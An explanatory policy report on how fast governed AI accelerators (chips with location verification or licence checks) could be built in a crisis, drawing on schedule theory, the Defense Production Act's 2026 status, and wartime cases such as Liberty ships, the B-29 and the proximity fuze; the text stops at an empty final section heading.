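# Compressing hardware development timelines under wartime or pandemic urgency

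## How hardware schedules work and what a governed accelerator is

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) used in data centres. A governed accelerator has built-in features that let an outside party, such as a regulator or treaty partner, verify or limit how its owner uses it. Political support for such chips may come only after a serious accident or attack involving AI. If a crisis did create that support, how soon could governed accelerators exist in useful numbers?

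New chips normally take years to develop. Governments have obtained other products much faster in emergencies, including cargo ships in the Second World War and vaccines in 2020. Whether those cases apply to AI chips depends on which part of the work became shorter each time. Comparing them requires a few ideas from the study of schedules.

### What a governed accelerator does

A government that bans the sale of a chip to a certain country may want to know whether a buyer has smuggled it there. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes location verification, which would let the chip's owner show that it has not gone to a forbidden destination. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip, and the server times the reply. Because no signal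 can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A cheating owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but would have to extract the key to make it seem nearer.

Offline licensing goes further, because the chip works only while it holds a valid licence. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sketches a design in which a security module on the chip checks for a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If the owner turns out to have bought the chip illegally, or blocks a legally required inspection, the issuer withholds the next key.

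Both are examples of a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature in a chip, or in hardware attached to it, that verifies or enforces a rule about how the chip is used. Much of the underlying technology is already on the market. Apple uses on-chip checks to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. But CNAS points out that manufacturers do not usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. A state trying to evade a treaty would have both the money and the access.

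The term "governed accelerator" covers products that vary widely in how hard they are to build. CNAS proposes starting with a firmware update (new low-level software for the chip) that adds an early form of licensing to exported chips, then moving to tamper-evident chips, on which any interference leaves a lasting trace, and later to tamper-proof ones. A firmware update might take months, while CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate hardware security.

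### Stages and the critical path

Any hardware programme passes through roughly six stages. Research establishes that the thing can work. In the design stage, engineers settle what to build, down to the last drawing or circuit. Qualification is the testing that shows a product works, is safe or is secure enough to use. Tooling means supplying the machines, moulds and production lines that the particular product needs. Production in quantity follows, then deployment, when users install the product and start using it. The stages overlap in practice, and a failed test can send a product back to an earlier one.

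Some tasks can run in parallel, while others must wait for earlier ones to finish. The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest possible schedule. The table uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic for a chip whose research is finished and which needs no new factory. "Verification" here means checking the design in simulation before sending it to the factory, and the production ramp is the increase in output from the first good chips to useful volume.

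| Task (invented example) | Months | Finished at month |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 12 |
| Verification | 8 | 20 |
| Fabrication of first chips | 4 | 24 |
| Packaging | 1 | 25 |
| Qualification | 4 | 29 |
| Production ramp | 6 | 35 |

The total is 35 months. If a crash effort halves the design time, the total falls to 29 months, a saving of only 17% even though design is the longest task. This is typical, because speeding up a stage can't save more time than the stage takes. Even eliminating a stage that makes up a third of the schedule would shorten the schedule by only a third.

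Shortening a task that is off the critical path does not shorten the programme. Suppose another team, working in parallel with the chip designers, needs 30 months to build the servers that issue licences. In the original plan the servers cause no delay, because the chips arrive at month 35. Once the faster design brings the chips forward to month 29, the servers arrive last and the programme finishes at month 30, saving five months instead of six.

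Mistakes cause even longer delays. If qualification reveals a flaw in the circuit, the chip needs a respin, a corrected version that must go through the factory again. Repeating fabrication, packaging and qualification takes nine months in the example, plus the time to find and fix the flaw. A single respin would cancel all the time saved by halving the design stage.

### Five ways to shorten a schedule

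The obvious way to speed up a task is to put more people and money on it. This works well when the work divides into independent pieces, and much less well when people must constantly consult one another. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, which takes up the time of those who already know the work. The number of pairs of people who might need to talk also grows faster than the team, from 45 pairs among 10 people to 190 among 20. Brooks admitted that his law was an oversimplification, and it applies to people who are added late; staff who join at the start do help. The law carries over fairly well to chip design and verification, which consist largely of writing and checking code. Fabrication has a harder limit,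 because a silicon wafer must go through its process steps one after another, regardless of how many engineers are employed.

Concurrency means starting a later stage before an earlier one is finished. In the example, the factory could begin the production ramp at month 25, alongside qualification, and reach full volume at month 31 instead of 35. This is called at-risk manufacturing because the company may have to scrap four months of output, or ship it with a known weakness, if the chip fails its tests at month 29. Stages cannot overlap where the later one needs something that only the earlier one can supply, as when a factory needs a circuit design before it can etch the chip.

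A programme can also pursue several designs at once. This does little to speed up any one design, but it reduces the risk of having to start over. If each of three designs has an even chance of success and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%, though the sponsor pays for three programmes to get one product. Assuming unrelated failures is optimistic, because three chip designs that depend on the same factory, or on the same unproven tamper-proof casing, can all fail together. They would also compete for the same small pool of specialists.

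Dropping the qualification tests entirely would bring the invented programme to full volume at month 31, no sooner than running them alongside production. A waiver would also let it ship before the results are in, but faults would then reach users. For a governed accelerator, the relevant faults are the ones an adversary would look for. Users may notice an ordinary bug, but an attacker who finds a way past a licence check has every reason to keep quiet about it. CNAS wants substantial testing before anyone relies on these mechanisms in hostile settings, including programmes that pay outsiders to find weaknesses.

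Finally, a customer can go ahead of other customers. Priority removes waiting time but does not speed up the work itself. If one of the four months of fabrication in the example is spent in the queue, priority saves only that month. It also delays other buyers' orders, and the advantage shrinks as more orders get priority.

### The Defense Production Act

The main American instrument for this kind of queue-jumping is the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides money to expand production through loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and some further powers, including the power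 to arrange voluntary agreements with industry. The original Act also included powers to requisition property, fix prices and wages, and settle labour disputes, which Congress dropped in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Title I works through priority ratings. A federal buyer marks a contract as rated, and the supplier must then rearrange its other work as needed to meet the delivery date. There are two ratings, DO and DX. DO-rated orders take precedence over unrated orders, and DX-rated orders, which the Defense Department keeps for its most urgent programmes, take precedence over both. The supplier places rated orders with its own suppliers, so the priority extends down the supply chain.

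The Act operates on domestic industry, but O'Gara and colleagues say advanced chip fabrication is concentrated in TSMC, a Taiwanese company. A rating binds an American chip designer but has no direct force in a factory in Taiwan. Title I also concerns what the government buys. On its face, it would let Washington obtain governed chips ahead of other customers but would not oblige a company to put a licence check into the chips it sells to everybody else.

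The legal threshold looks easier to meet. According to the Congressional Research Service, current law requires the President to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the need cannot be met without significant disruption to the civilian market. Presidents have read "national defence" broadly, at least for the Defense Production Act's spending powers. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists commitments totalling up to $592 million, of the $1 billion Congress provided in 2025, for a gas pipeline, power lines, coal-fired plants and a coal export terminal.

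A bigger difficulty in late 2026 is that most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025. A law of November 2025 revived them until 30 January 2026, as Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records, and the annual defence bill extended them to 30 September. The current extension came with a stopgap funding law, H.R. 6500, which the President signed on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). A committee draft of that law, Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the Act's expiry to 11 December 2026, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that the signed version extends. In mid-November Congress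 had not yet agreed on the next defence bill or Pentagon funding, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

Unless Congress extends the Defense Production Act again, federal agencies will lose the power to issue new rated contracts after 11 December. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* says they could arguably still place rated orders under framework contracts that already carry a rating. The Act's provision for voluntary agreements has no expiry date. The administration used it in June 2026 to bring weapons makers together over munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. None of the three latest extensions lasted much longer than eight months, so a 35-month hardware programme would run well past an extension of that length.

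A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 2031. It would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, so an AI crisis would first need a formal declaration. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill.

A rating also needs a funded contract. The text of H.R. 6500 in the Congressional Record (2026) bars the Defense Department from using its stopgap money to raise production rates or to start producing items that had no production funding in 2026 or earlier. A Pentagon order for governed accelerators placed in autumn 2026 would therefore have needed separate funds.

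### When the clock starts

The invented programme takes 35 months from the start of design to useful volume. From tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, it takes 15 months to reach useful volume and 5 to produce the first packaged sample. If the design drew on five years of earlier research, including that research brings the total to 95 months. All four figures are correct, so a press release, a memoir and an audit could each contain a different one without anyone intending to mislead.

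The fair measure for any historical comparison is lead time, which runs from the decision to build something until it is available in useful quantity, with a separate note of what already existed at the time of the decision. Accounts of fast programmes tend to begin at a dramatic moment, such as a declaration of war or the signing of a contract, and leave out the work engineers had already finished. They may also end at a first prototype or delivery, although a policymaker needs to know about the ten-thousandth unit.

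The decision on governed accelerators could come on the day of the crisis, months later when a law passes, or later still when governments and chip firms agree on what the feature must do. CNAS's estimate counts technical effort by leading firms, so it leaves out any time spent arguing beforehand. Work done before a crisis shortens the wait by leaving fewer tasks to do afterward. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that, given the lead times, technical research on these mechanisms "cannot be purely reactive".

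## Liberty ships: speeding up production of a settled design

In the autumn of 1940 German submarines were sinking British cargo ships faster than Britain could replace them. A British mission went to the United States to order more, but the American yards able to build ocean-going freighters were already busy. So the mission ordered 60 ships, the Ocean class, from new yards in California and Maine. It based them on an existing British design to save time.

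In January 1941 President Roosevelt announced a much larger emergency programme. The US Maritime Commission, the federal agency responsible for merchant shipping, adopted the same British design, and the ships it ordered became known as Liberty ships. They were 441 feet long and had a top speed of only about 11 knots. They used a nineteenth-century type of steam engine, which suited the Commission because many firms could make it and the Navy wanted the more modern turbines for warships.

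The Commission's engineers altered the British plans, switching the boilers from coal to oil and replacing much of the riveting with welding. They then largely froze the design so that many yards could work from the same drawings and order interchangeable parts. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) counts 2,699 ships from 16 yards over four years, while other counts run to 2,710 ships from 18 yards. Each ship cost about $2 million, and the class cost more than $5 billion, excluding the cost of the new yards. Between 1930 and 1937, American yards had built only 71 merchant ships, according to a UNC Charlotte case study.

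### Taking work off the slipway

A shipyard traditionally assembled a hull piece by piece on a slipway, the sloping berth from which it is launched. A slipway holds one hull at a time, so a yard's output depends on how long each hull occupies it. The Liberty yards did much of the work elsewhere, which Thompson calls a revolutionary aspect of the programme. Crews built whole sections of the ship in sheds and open areas nearby, and cranes lifted the sections onto the slipway to be joined. Companies that had never worked on ships supplied parts from farther away.

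Prefabrication took tasks off the critical path. Ships would come out faster even if the total work stayed the same, because several crews were working on the same ship at once in different places.

Welding made it easier to build ships with inexperienced workers. To rivet two plates together, a small team has to overlap them, line up rows of holes and hammer in each hot rivet. A single welder can join the plates by melting metal along the seam. In a shed, the crew can also turn a section over so that the welder always works facing down, the easiest position to learn. Naval Gazing (2021), a website on naval history, contrasts mass production with the older approach, in which skilled workers built high-quality ships in small numbers. The new yards divided shipbuilding into narrow jobs, and a recruit with no experience could learn one of them in weeks.

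### How much faster the ships came

The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel laying to delivery at the end of December 1941. By 1943 the average was about 40 days, and the yards together were completing roughly three ships a day.

In the most famous case, a yard in Richmond, California, run by the industrialist Henry J. Kaiser, launched the *Robert E. Peary* in November 1942, about four and a half days after laying its keel. The yard had organised the attempt for publicity. Workers had assembled unusually large sections beforehand, so much of the labour took place before the keel was laid, and a good deal of fitting-out remained after the launch. The yard could not have built every ship this way, because the attempt concentrated its workers, cranes and finished parts on one hull.

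Even the ordinary 40-day figure leaves out prefabrication before the keel was laid. Labour hours are a better measure of how much the work shrank. Between December 1941 and December 1944, the hours needed to build one Liberty ship fell by 55%. That is a factor of a little over two, while the time from keel to delivery fell by a factor of about six. Most of the difference must come from putting more people to work on each ship at once and doing more of the work before the keel was laid.

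### The learning curve

Economists have studied the fall in labour hours closely because it seems to fit a simple rule. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of building a given aircraft model in a given plant falls by a constant percentage each time the plant's cumulative output doubles. As a formula:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

Here C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, or the labour hours it takes, C(1) is the same measure for the first unit, and b sets how steeply that measure falls. If each doubling cuts hours by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. Suppose the first ship takes a million hours.

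| Ship | Doublings since the first | Labour hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2nd | 1 | 800,000 |
| 4th | 2 | 640,000 |
| 64th | 6 | about 262,000 |

The savings come quickly at first and then slow down. The second ship takes 200,000 fewer hours to build than the first, but the 64th takes only about 66,000 fewer than the 32nd.

Spreading the work over many yards therefore means each yard gains less experience. If 16 yards share 2,700 ships equally, each builds about 170, and on this invented curve a yard's last ship takes 19% of the hours of its first. A single yard building all 2,700 would get down to 8%. The Commission had little choice, because no single yard had enough slipways to build them all in time. The loss is smaller if yards learn from one another. A study of 57 types of wartime ship by Thornton and Thompson found that experience passed between yards could matter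 quite a lot, though the result depended on how they measured it.

### What caused the gains

The curve doesn't show why the hours needed to build a Liberty ship fell. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed most of the fall to learning by doing, meaning that workers and managers got better at the job by repeating it. The cause affects how a government should plan a crash programme. If repetition drives the gains, it should place large orders early and expect the first units to be slow, but if new machinery drives them, it can buy much of the improvement before production starts.

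Thompson found in wartime records at the National Archives that earlier studies had left out investment in equipment and changes in ship quality. The yards kept adding cranes and other equipment as they delivered ships, so a calculation based only on cumulative output attributes the equipment's effect to experience. Thompson's first draft (1997) examined Calship, one of the largest yards, and measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures. It concluded that more capital, lower quality, and changes in technology and in how fully the yard used its capacity accounted for virtually all the increase in output per worker. The published article, Thompson (2001), more cautiously reports that estimates of the learning rate are sensitive to including the capital data, and that the yards achieved part of the productivity gain by sacrificing quality. Learning may still explain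 some of the gain, but less than Rapping thought.

Liberty ships are only one product, and data on output and cost more generally make it hard to isolate the effect of experience. In peacetime, falling costs lead to lower prices, and customers buy more, so high output and low cost go together even if experience has no effect. Output also tends to grow steadily over time, which makes the effect of experience hard to separate from that of better tools and methods spreading through the whole economy.

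Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used the war as a natural experiment to get around both difficulties. The military ordered what it needed for combat, more or less regardless of price, and its orders rose sharply and then fell. The fall is useful because it shows what happens to costs when production slows. Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and never matched that rate again. Labour hours per vehicle kept falling anyway, which suggests that the number already built mattered more than the current rate of production.

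Their model adds a time trend to Wright's formula:

c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Z is cumulative output, t is time, c₀ is a constant, and a is the rate at which costs would fall even if experience stopped growing. They fitted the equation to three sets of wartime data. The table converts their estimates of b into the percentage fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative output.

| Data | Series | Fall per doubling | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
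|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of individual military products | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Army contract price indices | 10 | 7% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the contributions of experience and the time trend as roughly similar. The 20% in the worked example comes from the labour data, with experience as the only explanation allowed. It is a poor guide to cost in general because 124 of the 152 labour series are for aircraft, which were improving rapidly. The much broader set of 523 products shows a fall of only about 4% per doubling once the model allows for time. The contract-price result is also fragile, since the effect of experience disappears when each branch of the Army has its own time trend.

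These results do not contradict Thompson's. Lafond and colleagues say that their "experience" effect includes anything that grows with output, such as research on a product, and new cranes at a shipyard would count too. Their results show that large orders tend to bring costs down, but not how. A 1945 study by Allan Searle, which they cite, found that the rate of improvement differed more between shipyards than between types of ship built in the same yard, which suggests that management was part of the reason costs fell.

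Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, looked more closely at production inside factories, using monthly reports from 61 aircraft plants that made 83 models. The military tended to send orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest, so a link between large orders and good performance would not show that the orders improved performance. Ilzetzki therefore used the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft as a stand-in for demand. If bomber production rose across the country, the cause was probably a change in strategy that had little to do with how well any one plant was run.

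On this measure, each additional 1% of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. Ilzetzki measured output against both labour and capital, so installing more machines would not by itself raise a plant's productivity. Plants already running close to full capacity gained 60% to 100% more than others in the year after a rise in demand. A plant with idle machines can meet a new order by running extra shifts, but a full one has to change how it works. The busy plants sent more work to subcontractors, and Ilzetzki found suggestive evidence that they were also quicker to adopt production lines. The aircraft industry had a lot to gain from such changes because it had built planes almost by hand before the war. A factory that already runs efficient production lines would probably gain less.

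### Broken hulls

On the night of 16 January 1943, the T2 tanker *Schenectady* cracked in half at the dock in Portland, Oregon, soon after finishing its sea trials. It was not a Liberty ship, but it too had a welded hull, and similar cracks were appearing across the emergency fleet.

An official Board of Investigation reviewed 4,694 welded merchant ships of all types. TWI, a British welding research organisation, says that 970 of them, about one in five, had fractured. Most of these fractures did not threaten the ship. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) reports that the deck or bottom broke completely in 25 cases, that eight of those ships were lost, and that structural failures killed 26 people. The article defends Kaiser's record and appeared on the history blog of Kaiser Permanente, the health-care company he founded, but its figures come from the Board.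 UNC Charlotte gives a higher count of 127 ships with fractures in the most serious class, which seems to include damage short of a complete break.

The Board blamed a combination of notches and unsuitable steel. A notch is any sharp corner or flaw where stress concentrates. Some of the steel in these ships turned brittle in cold water or air, so a crack that started at a notch could run a long way. It was 23°F (−5°C) when the *Schenectady* broke. The Board rejected the popular explanation that stresses left in the hull by welding were tearing ships apart.

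Inexperienced welders were only partly responsible. UNC Charlotte reports that investigators examined 2,504 fractures and attributed 25% to bad workmanship alone, 20% to bad workmanship combined with poor design, and 55% to designs so poor that perfect workmanship would hardly have helped. The Liberty's square hatch corners, for example, were notches in the design. Workmanship seems to have mattered more in the T2 tankers, where TWI says half of the fractures began in welds unrelated to a design fault. So Thompson is probably right that haste lowered quality, but more careful welding would not have prevented most of the fractures.

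The change from rivets to welds had made old weaknesses more dangerous. A crack in a riveted hull often stops at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull is effectively one continuous piece of steel, so the crack can keep going. Shipbuilders knew that steel of the *Schenectady*'s quality was acceptable for riveted ships, as TWI points out, but nobody had established that it was safe in a welded one. The Commission had changed how the pieces of a proven design were joined, so the evidence that the old ships were sound did not fully carry over to the new ones. The same problem could arise if the designer of a proven AI chip added a licence check in a hurry.

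Engineers redrew the plans with rounded hatch corners and added crack arrestors, which are strips or riveted seams that stop a crack from spreading. Yards also made these changes to ships already in service. According to UNC Charlotte, no ship with these anti-fracture devices failed during the war. The repairs worked well partly because workers could reach the weak points and add or reshape steel without replacing the ship.

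### How long the programme took from the decision

Roosevelt announced the programme in January 1941, and the first ship, although of an existing type, arrived almost 12 months later, at the end of December. Its keel was not laid until the end of April because the Commission first had to place contracts, prepare drawings and get new yards started. Mass output came in 1943, about two years after the decision. During those two years, the building time per ship fell from 244 days to 40.

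The programme provides little evidence about how quickly engineers can design something new, because it began with a working design. The same limitation applies to most of the research on wartime learning. Lafond and colleagues note that American factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, and caution that their results are therefore less applicable to products that go through successive designs. For example, Boeing had been developing the B-17 bomber since 1934, and had built only 134 of an eventual 6,981 by the time it settled on the version it would mass-produce. A learning curve for the B-17 therefore covers almost all of the aircraft but leaves out most of the years spent settling the design.

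For governed accelerators, the Liberty ships are therefore most relevant to the production ramp, once engineers have a working chip. Even there the comparison is loose, since a chip factory cannot take on thousands of untrained recruits or divide a wafer into sections for separate crews. The B-29 bomber and the proximity fuze are better evidence about the earlier stages, because engineers had to design them from scratch during the same war.

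## The B-29 bomber and the proximity fuze: new designs in wartime

The Boeing B-29 Superfortress was the largest bomber used in the Second World War. Its crew worked in a pressurised cabin and aimed its gun turrets by remote control. The proximity fuze was a radio small enough to fit in the nose of an artillery shell, and it set off the shell when an aircraft came near.

### Ordering a bomber before it flew

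In November 1939 General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Corps, asked for permission to develop a bomber that could reach a target 2,000 miles away and return. Normally a new aircraft had to pass rigorous service tests before the Air Corps bought it. For example, the Air Corps ordered 13 of Boeing's earlier heavy bomber, the B-17, six months after its first successful test flight and waited another year for the first delivery. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the service's official history, Arnold estimated that normal procedure could not supply the new bomber before 1945.

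So the Air Corps overlapped the stages. On 17 May 1941, on the basis of blueprints and a wooden mock-up, it authorised Boeing to start manufacturing B-29s as soon as the company was ready. The decision became known as "the three-billion-dollar gamble". When the first B-29 took off 16 months later, more than 1,600 were already on order.

The table counts months from Arnold's request. The last two dates come from the Air & Space Forces Association's *The B-29's Battle of Kansas* (2012), and the others from the official history.

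| Date | Event | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 1939 | Arnold asks to develop the bomber | 0 |
| 29 January 1940 | Air Corps sends its requirements to five manufacturers | 3 |
| 6 September 1940 | Air Corps orders prototypes | 10 |
| 17 May 1941 | Air Corps authorises production | 18 |
| 21 September 1942 | First flight | 34 |
| 18 February 1943 | Second prototype crashes | 39 |
| July 1943 | First production aircraft | 44 |
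| 15 April 1944 | 150 aircraft ready for combat | 53 |
| 5 June 1944 | First combat mission | 55 |

The Air Corps also paid for a rival design, the B-32. It ordered two prototypes from Consolidated Aircraft on the same day it ordered two B-29 prototypes from Boeing. The B-32 flew two weeks before the B-29 but then needed a redesign. A later volume of *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes it as insurance against failure of the B-29. It would have been a very late replacement, because the service had accepted only 13 production B-32s by the end of 1944. Only 15 ever saw combat. The B-32 also used the same Wright engine as the B-29, so it gave no protection against engine trouble, the B-29's worst fault.

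### Modification centres and the Battle of Kansas

That engine, the R-3350, had first run in 1937. Its maker, Curtiss-Wright, then put its money into engines it was already mass-producing. The Air & Space Forces Association says the R-3350 therefore never had the long test programme it needed. It overheated, and when it caught fire its magnesium parts fed the flames.

On 18 February 1943, fire broke out in two engines of the second prototype and spread to the wings. The aircraft crashed into a meat-packing plant in Seattle. Ortensie, in *"Battle of Kansas" and the Birth of the Superfortress*, lists the dead as the test pilot Edmund Allen, his crew of ten, 19 people in the plant and a firefighter. Boeing lost its most experienced B-29 staff, and the programme lost several months while engineers reduced the fire hazard. The factories kept preparing, and the first production aircraft appeared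 five months after the crash.

Production had now run ahead of the design. Flight tests and combat experience kept leading to changes, and a new type of gun turret alone caused weeks of delay. Workers could correct a fault on their own production line as soon as they found it, but getting the same correction into aircraft on other lines was harder because three companies were building B-29s at four plants, in Washington state, Kansas, Georgia and Nebraska.

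The Army Air Forces (formerly the Air Corps) let the factories finish aircraft to an out-of-date design, then flew them to modification centres, where separate crews brought them up to combat standard. Halting every production line for every change would have greatly reduced output. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes freezing a design for mass production as a compromise between quantity and quality. The modification centres postponed that compromise, but parts of many aircraft had to be built twice.

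They soon fell behind. Few had enough hangar space, so much of the work took place outdoors during a Kansas winter. By January 1944 the factories had built 97 B-29s, of which 16 were serviceable. President Roosevelt had promised the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek that B-29s based in China would be bombing Japan by the spring.

Arnold visited Kansas on 9 March and found no aircraft ready for combat. In a memo quoted by Ortensie, he called the programme "void of organization, management, and leadership". He gave it priority over everything else his service was buying and put a general in charge on site. Suppliers dropped other work to send missing parts, and Boeing sent 600 workers. They strengthened airframes with steel plates, replaced whole rudders and resoldered thousands of electrical connections, in temperatures between about −19°C and −7°C. Sometimes they could work for only 20 minutes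 before warming up at a heater. Five weeks later, 150 aircraft were ready. The effort became known as the Battle of Kansas.

Despite Brooks's law, adding hundreds of people to this late project sped it up, probably because the work could be divided by aircraft. Crews fixing rudders on different planes had little need to consult each other, and many of the newcomers already knew the B-29 from the factory.

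### What the overlap saved and what it cost

According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the first B-29 units left for overseas four years after the first design submissions, instead of the expected five, a reduction of 20%. As a rough check, the B-17 took about 18 months to go from first flight to first delivery, while the B-29 took ten.

The second estimate is probably too low, because an order for 13 B-17s did not require new factories. Work on Boeing's B-29 plant at Wichita began in June 1941 and took 18 months. If the Air Corps had waited until six months after the B-29's first flight to start the plant, as it had waited to order the B-17, the plant would have been finished in about September 1944. Starting the factories early may have saved more time than starting the aircraft early. The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, similarly attributes the success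 of the whole American aircraft programme largely to the expansion of factories in 1940 and 1941, before or just as the country entered the war.

In its final stage, the B-29 program lost some of the time it had saved earlier. The first 150 aircraft fit for combat were ready nine months after the first production aircraft, so delivery figures for 1943 greatly overstate how many the air force could use.

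The air force sent the B-29 overseas with an untested engine and, in effect, carried out part of the engine's qualification in combat. Five B-29s on the way to their bases crashed near Karachi within two days, as engines failed in the heat. Ortensie reports that engine systems directly caused 14 of the 29 B-29 crashes up to May 1944. Investigators traced many failures to badly made valves, and blamed one of the faults on pressure to meet delivery dates. In the first combat mission, against railway yards in Bangkok, 14 of 98 aircraft turned back, five crashed on landing and fewer than two dozen bombs hit the target. The Air & Space Forces Association says that engine trouble brought down more B-29s than the Japanese did.

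The programme also used scarce materials, with each B-29 airframe needing the same weight of them as eleven P-51 fighters. It cost $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project. By the end of August 1945 the service had accepted 3,763 B-29s. The labour needed to build each one had fallen from more than 150,000 hours to 20,000, a far steeper drop than in the Liberty yards.

### A radio inside a shell

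In 1940 anti-aircraft gunners had two kinds of fuze. A contact fuze went off only if the shell hit the aircraft. A time fuze went off after a set number of seconds, so gunners had to predict how long the shell would take to reach a moving target, and a slight error made the shell burst too far away to do harm.

The proximity fuze made that prediction unnecessary. The Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes* explains how it worked. A tiny transmitter sent out a continuous radio wave, using the shell as the aerial, and an aircraft reflected some of the wave back. Because the shell and the aircraft were moving relative to each other, the reflection returned at a slightly different frequency (the Doppler effect), and the two waves combined to produce a low-frequency ripple. An amplifier boosted this ripple, which grew stronger as the shell got closer. When the ripple was strong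 enough, it tripped an electronic switch that released a stored charge into the detonator. In the Navy's 5-inch shells this happened about 70 feet from the target.

Such a circuit was easy enough to build on a laboratory bench, but making one that could survive being fired from a gun was much harder, because radios then depended on vacuum tubes, sealed glass bulbs with a delicate heated filament inside. According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), the gun subjected the parts to an acceleration 20,000 times that of gravity, the shell then spun about 500 times a second, and everything had to fit in a space roughly the size of a pint milk bottle.

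British scientists had fairly promising proximity fuzes for bombs and rockets but believed a version for guns was not achievable during the war. German engineers had started work on proximity fuzes in the early 1930s and were still developing them when the fighting in Europe ended.

### Testing by firing

American work on the proximity fuze began in August 1940, 16 months before the country entered the war. A new government research committee gave the job to Section T, led by the physicist Merle Tuve at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. The group first compared several ways of detecting an aircraft, including sound, heat, light and radio. It had almost finished a light-sensitive fuze by early 1941, but the fuze's cells could not withstand the spin of a fired shell, and it would have worked only in daylight. By spring the group had settled on radio.

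Section T's main method was to fire parts from a gun, recover them and see what had broken. One early gun was a length of gas pipe set up in a farmyard. The engineers fired it straight up, and the homemade shells fell back into the field.

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1940 | Dropping commercial tubes on concrete and armour plate | Tubes prove tougher than expected |
| April 1941 | Firing a small radio transmitter from a 37 mm gun | Receivers pick up its signal throughout the flight |
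| September 1941 | Firing a complete fuze | It works at the end of its flight |
| 29 January 1942 | Firing a batch from a 5-inch naval gun | 52% go off on nearing the water, five miles away |
| April 1942 | Firing at a full-size aircraft hung from a balloon | Fuzes appear to burst in the right place |
| 12 August 1942 | The cruiser *Cleveland* fires at radio-controlled aircraft | Four shells destroy all three |

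A complete fuze had functioned once before September 1941, when Section T began firing batches at the Navy's proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia. Most of the fuzes in those batches went off too early. The engineers found that vibrations from the transmitter tube's two filaments combined into a signal that could affect the amplifier in the same way as a signal from an aircraft. They switched to a tube with a single filament and improved the tubes' glass and cushioning. In January 1942, just over half of a batch worked.

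The Navy considered 52% good enough and told the Crosley Corporation, a radio manufacturer, to begin pilot production without delay. Gunners were already firing large numbers of time-fuzed shells in the hope that one would burst close enough to an aircraft, so a new fuze that worked half the time would still be a great improvement. Howeth reports that naval gunners fired about 9,100 proximity-fuzed and 27,200 time-fuzed 5-inch shells at aircraft in 1943, and that the proximity-fuzed shells accounted for 51% of the hits. A proximity-fuzed shell was therefore about three times as likely to score a hit as a time-fuzed one.

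The Navy was much stricter about safety than about reliability. A dud wasted a shell, but a shell that exploded at the muzzle could kill the gun crew, so the standard allowed no more than one muzzle burst in a million rounds. A clockwork device to keep the fuze inactive for the first fraction of a second was not ready until mid-1942, several months after the Navy had accepted the 52% success rate. Pilot-production fuzes later reached 70%.

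Testing continued after mass production of the fuze began in September 1942. According to *APL and the VT Fuze*, a 1962 history published by the laboratory that took over Section T's work, the Navy at first flew a tenth of each day's output across the country to Dahlgren for firing. Kolakowski, in *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History*, estimates that testing used 1.8 million of the 22 million fuzes made during the war. Contracts had what Howeth calls fluid specifications, which let manufacturers add improvements without waiting for a new model.

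Even a large number of test firings could miss a fault if the tests differed from real use. In tests, engineers spun the safety device for a British version of the fuze faster than the British guns would, so they did not notice that it failed at the lower speed. Other faults took time to appear. The first batteries deteriorated after several months in tropical storage, and fuzes with longer-lasting batteries were not ready for the fleet until about May 1944. Moisture was still ruining fuzes in storage at the end of the war.

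### From handmade tubes to 70,000 fuzes a day

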